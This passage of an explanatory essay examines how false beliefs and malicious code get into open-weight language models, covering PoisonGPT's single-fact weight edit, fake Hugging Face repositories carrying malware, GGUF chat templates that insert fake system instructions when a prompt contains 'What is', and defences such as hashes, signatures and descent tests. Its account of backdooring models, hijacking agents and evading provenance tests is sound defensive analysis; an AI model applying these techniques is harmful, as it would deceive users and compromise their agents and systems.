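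PoisonGPT's false belief was probably shallow. Its developers report no tests of related questions, such as which country won the race to the moon. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME edits about famous subjects rarely carry over to questions that need inference, so the edit probably changed one answer without changing the model's other answers about the space race.

Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that people downloaded the model over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking its rules on deceptive content. The fake page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it did not mention the edit. Hugging Face disabled the model after Mithril publicly admitted what it had done, so the takedown is not evidence that the site could have found the edit itself.

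Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, raised some of the strongest doubts about the danger. He told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that hardly anyone would have left out the "h" by accident. He also called the consequences minor. But the company's blog post warns that such attacks could end up "shaking entire democracies".

Mithril's post also promotes the company's own product, AICert, a tool meant to prove which data and code produced a model, and invites readers to join the waiting list. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement, and that the company had really shown how little anyone knows about models' training data. But she agreed that existing ways of examining models can miss important behaviour.

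The commercial interest is a good reason to discount the talk of democracies, but it gives little reason to doubt the edit, since the post includes the code and other researchers have made thousands of similar edits. The impersonation is the weaker part of the demonstration. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to EleutherAI's account, so the trick depended on users misreading the name.

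### The imitation models of 2026

Attackers have since used the same trick on a much larger scale, but to steal from people and not to misinform them.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. By early May, a copy of its page had appeared on Hugging Face under the account Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The part of the script that fetched it had a name that made it look like a file integrity check.

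The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, the security company that reported it, thinks someone almost certainly inflated those numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names in one of two automatic patterns. heise online, an established German technology outlet, confirms the main facts in *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* and refers readers to HiddenLayer for the affected files. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) also lists six related uploads that used a similar script, with names borrowed from popular models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

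An October news report in Russian, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), described fakes that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker on the computers of people who thought they were running Qwen2. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious ones. All five were in GGUF, a file format that people often use to run models on their own computers. Two hid a program for controlling the victim's computer after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model doesn't read. The other three targeted AI agents.

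| Case | What the uploader changed or added | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | One fact in the weights | To demonstrate a false belief and promote a product |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A script beside the model | To steal passwords and cryptocurrency |
| Fake Qwen2, October 2026 | A mining program, in one case with no model | To mine cryptocurrency |
| Five GGUF models, November 2026 | Hidden programs and altered chat templates | To take over computers and AI agents |

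Only PoisonGPT involved a false belief, but the altered chat templates come fairly close in technique. A chat template is a small program, stored in the same file as the weights, that formats each conversation before the model reads it. In the three files aimed at agents, the template inserted fake system instructions whenever a user's message contained a phrase such as "What is". Someone could use the same method to insert a false claim about microchips just before any question about vaccines.

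Comparing the complete files would then reveal the change, but comparing the weights alone would not, because they would match the original exactly. A claim inserted this way is a hidden prompt, and the model would probably drop it more easily when challenged than it would a claim implanted by synthetic documents.

### What can an absence of known cases show?

There seems to be no confirmed case of someone secretly implanting a false belief in an open-weight model to mislead the public. The examples of misuse in Youssef and colleagues' position paper all come from research. The maker of the Texan anti-vaccine chatbot did deliberately train falsehoods into a real model, using articles from a conspiracy site, but was open about the chatbot's purpose.

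The malware cases were discovered because malware has to do something that other software can detect, such as contact a server, whereas an implanted belief does not. The tool released after the November scan checks for hidden data and altered chat templates, so it would not have flagged PoisonGPT. The figure of "five in three million" therefore doesn't estimate how many models contain implanted beliefs.

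Users who notice a wrong answer are also unlikely to report tampering. Youssef and colleagues argue that users will attribute the error to the model's poor performance, which is usually the right explanation.

The lack of known cases proves little about how many secretly altered models are in circulation. Nobody knows how likely such a model is to be exposed, but suppose each had a 1% chance, independently of the others. If 100 were in circulation, the chance that none had been exposed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300, it would be about 5%. Under this assumption, the lack of known cases would be good evidence against there being many hundreds of such models, but poor evidence against there being a few dozen.

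The chance of exposure must be much higher for a popular model with an obvious falsehood, because many people would ask about the topic and some would compare the answer with another model's. The chance is harder to estimate for obscure models or obscure claims. There may also be few cases because few people have tried. Stealing passwords pays better, and anyone who wants a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory can put the theory in its prompt.

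### Official accounts that come from the developer

A model can also have a false belief when its developer first releases it. A government may want companies to train models to repeat its account of a disputed event, and some American politicians say this has happened in China. ANI's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over security risks* quotes a claim that Chinese models are "trained by China's censorship regime".

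That accusation comes from politicians who want American companies to stop using these models, and they offered no test results. Better evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The centre is part of a government that competes with China, but others can check its result because the weights are public.

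Counting the official narratives a model repeats does not show how they got into the model. The developer may have trained the model to give them, or the model may have learned them from Chinese websites, where censors had already removed other versions of events. In the second case, the developer may not have intended the result.

A model that refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 may still represent them as having happened, so refusal alone doesn't show that it holds a false belief. A tester could check with a truth probe or by having the model continue raw text, as in the auditing experiments. A model that describes the events falsely in every setting would be a better example of an implanted belief.

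Model diffing is much less useful here because there is no clean original. An auditor could compare the base and chat models if the developer published both and added the official account only during chat training. If the account was already in the pretraining text, both models would contain it.

### Why American companies' suppliers matter

Chinese open-weight models are now part of ordinary American products. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of an inquiry into their use, including the models' origin, data and training, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

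Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one could take six months.

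These numbers weaken the objection, discussed by Youssef and colleagues, that altered open-weight models can't do much harm because most people use closed ones. They replied that journalists and organisations concerned about privacy do use open models, and that other people read the output. Airbnb's guests are a much larger group of indirect users, and few of them could know which model is answering.

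Still, a false belief matters only when it comes up. An assistant that deals with cancelled bookings will rarely discuss the history of Taiwan, so a false belief about consumer law would be more worrying. The committees acknowledge that running the model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but hosting it there doesn't change its beliefs, because the weights are the same on any server.

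The committees also found that much of this use is hard to track. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are little help in tracking it. The joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products "without disclosing its origin". *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), published when the inquiry began, gave the example of Composer 2, a model from the American coding company Cursor that was reportedly built on one from China's Moonshot AI.

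If an auditor found a false belief in Moonshot's model, Cursor's customers would want to know whether they were using a model derived from it. Several provenance checks could help, and each tests for something different.

| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| File hash | Is this exactly the same file? |
| Publisher's signature | Who released it? |
| Training record | What did the developer reportedly do to it? |
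| Statistical test of descent | Which earlier model did it probably come from? |

### File hashes

A hash is a short code that software calculates from every byte of a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible.

Anyone who compared the hash of the fake EleuterAI model with the hash of EleutherAI's own file would have seen that the two differed, because even ROME's change to a single matrix alters the file's hash. But a hash taken from the fake page would have matched, because it would have been computed from the edited file.

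infosecge's *Fake OpenAI Model on HuggingFace Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, a post by a security architect, advises companies to keep a list of approved hashes and to refer to models by hash instead of by name. This prevents anyone from swapping the file after the company has approved it. It would also faithfully preserve an implant that was there when the company approved it.

Hashes are less useful for converted files. Compressing a model to four bits per weight changes nearly the whole file, so its hash can't match the developer's even if nobody tampered with the model. The user needs a hash from whoever converted the file, and a reason to trust them.

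### Signatures

A digital signature connects a file to its publisher. The publisher calculates the file's hash and combines it with a secret number, called a private key, to make the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key could have made it. The check fails if the file changes afterwards, so people can still verify a file that has passed through several websites, as open-weight models often do.

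Users also have to know whose key it is. The people behind the EleuterAI account could have made their own key and signed the edited model with it. The signature would have been valid, and it would have reassured a user who didn't notice the missing "h" in the name.

Even a signature from a correctly identified publisher doesn't show whether the model's beliefs are true. After Hugging Face disabled the fake account, Mithril directed people who wanted to test PoisonGPT to a copy under the company's own name. If Mithril had signed that copy, a user could have verified that the file came from Mithril and that nobody had changed it since, but the model could still have told them that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to walk on the moon.

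A signature gives the user someone to hold responsible, but the signer may not have implanted the belief. A company might fine-tune a model without knowing that someone else had altered it, then sign the result.

### Training records

A training record lists what went into a model, such as the model it started from, the data and the training method. An *AI bill of materials* is one such record, named after the list of parts for a machine.

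A model's provenance record may be accurate but incomplete. Youssef and colleagues imagine someone who publishes a model for summarising news and says they fine-tuned it on a large set of articles. The claim is true, and the model is better at summaries, but the publisher also made one malicious edit afterwards and did not disclose it. Ruling out the edit would require showing that the stated training alone produced the model.

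Repeating the training would not show whether someone had tampered with a model. Huynh and Hardouin point out that small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to get the same weights twice, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway. The weights from two untampered runs could easily differ by more than a ROME edit would change them.

The alternative is to create the evidence during training. AICert was meant to do this by issuing a cryptographic proof linking a model to specific data and code. If such a proof covered every step up to the final file, it would rule out a secret edit, which a signature can't do.

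A certificate of the training data would not show that the data was true. Somebody could correctly certify that they had trained a model on false documents about baking cakes. The user would at least know which documents to read, but there could be tens of thousands, and they might look like ordinary cookery writing to anyone who didn't already know the right oven temperature. A certificate that covered only the fine-tuning would also leave out anything already in the base model.

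Youssef and colleagues also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits. The badge could encourage honest publishers to keep better records, but someone spreading a lie could choose not to apply or declare only the harmless edits.

### Testing descent by comparing answers

Without a trustworthy record of a model's origin, an auditor can still test whether it seems to descend from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) does this without access to either model's weights. Fine-tuning usually preserves most of a model's behavior, so a fine-tuned model should continue random text more like its parent than like unrelated models.

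The tester gives both models the same short, random prompts and records the first token that each produces. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are no use because almost every model would give the same answer. The similarity between the two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T

Here T is the number of prompts. No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models agree fairly often too. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several *control models* that are known not to be its parent. Call the similarity to one of these μᵢ. A standard statistical test then measures whether the gap is too big to be chance:

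z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

The p in this formula is the average of μ and μᵢ, and a larger z means that chance is a less likely explanation.

For example, suppose a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent on 460 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten control models on 400. The z-score is about 2.7, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. With ten comparisons, there are ten chances of a fluke, so the method uses stricter limits than the usual 5%, starting at 0.5% for the clearest gap. The suspect passes because 0.3% is below even that limit. With the same percentages on only 100 prompts, chance would produce such a gap about 20% of the time, and the test would be inconclusive.

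Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on over 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the family links it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones. Using 500 more carefully chosen prompts gave similar accuracy. When the tester started with one candidate parent, almost every link the method reported was correct.

With more prompts, the test found more of the real links but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. Two medical models, for example, could resemble each other just because they had learned from similar texts. The test's accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of control models. With four chosen at random, only 55% of the reported links were correct in one collection of models, and under 10% in another that contained more specialised ones.

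The method could help find products that use a model with a known problem, one of the uses Nikolić and colleagues propose. However, the models they tested had at most four billion weights, far fewer than the leading Chinese ones. They also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Someone who knew about the test could try to evade it by training the model more heavily or adding noise to its outputs.

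This test can identify a model's parent but can't detect a small edit, because the more precise an edit is, the more the altered model resembles its parent. The test would presumably trace PoisonGPT to GPT-J easily, since PoisonGPT is GPT-J with one matrix changed and should agree with it on nearly every prompt, but it would miss the false belief about Gagarin.

A provenance test also can't show that a descendant inherited a false belief. Later fine-tuning may have removed the belief, as it removes many knowledge edits. Once the test has identified the family, someone still has to prompt the descendant about the claim.

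### Signing standards and legal duties

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Signing was evidently still not routine a year later, since the infosecge post about the fake Privacy Filter urged readers to press vendors and platforms to support it. The post also says that casual users could not easily tell the fake from the real model without checking a hash or signature.

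The law requires little so far. Youssef and colleagues point to Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which recognises the risk that people will deliberately alter models and requires measures against it. That article applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical care, not to every model uploaded to a website. In early 2025, they found that most other rules either ignored such risks or covered only a model's original training and data.

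In the United States, the House chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). None of these is a legal duty yet, although Huynh and Hardouin wrote in 2023 that the US government had recently called for an AI bill of materials. A separate bill advancing in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

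A bill of materials would help Airbnb or DoorDash find every product that depends on a given model, which would save a lot of time if somebody discovered a false belief in it. The proposed ban is cruder. It might keep official Chinese accounts of history out of government work, but it would also exclude Chinese models that answer accurately on the relevant subjects. It would not have stopped PoisonGPT, which was an altered copy of an American model.
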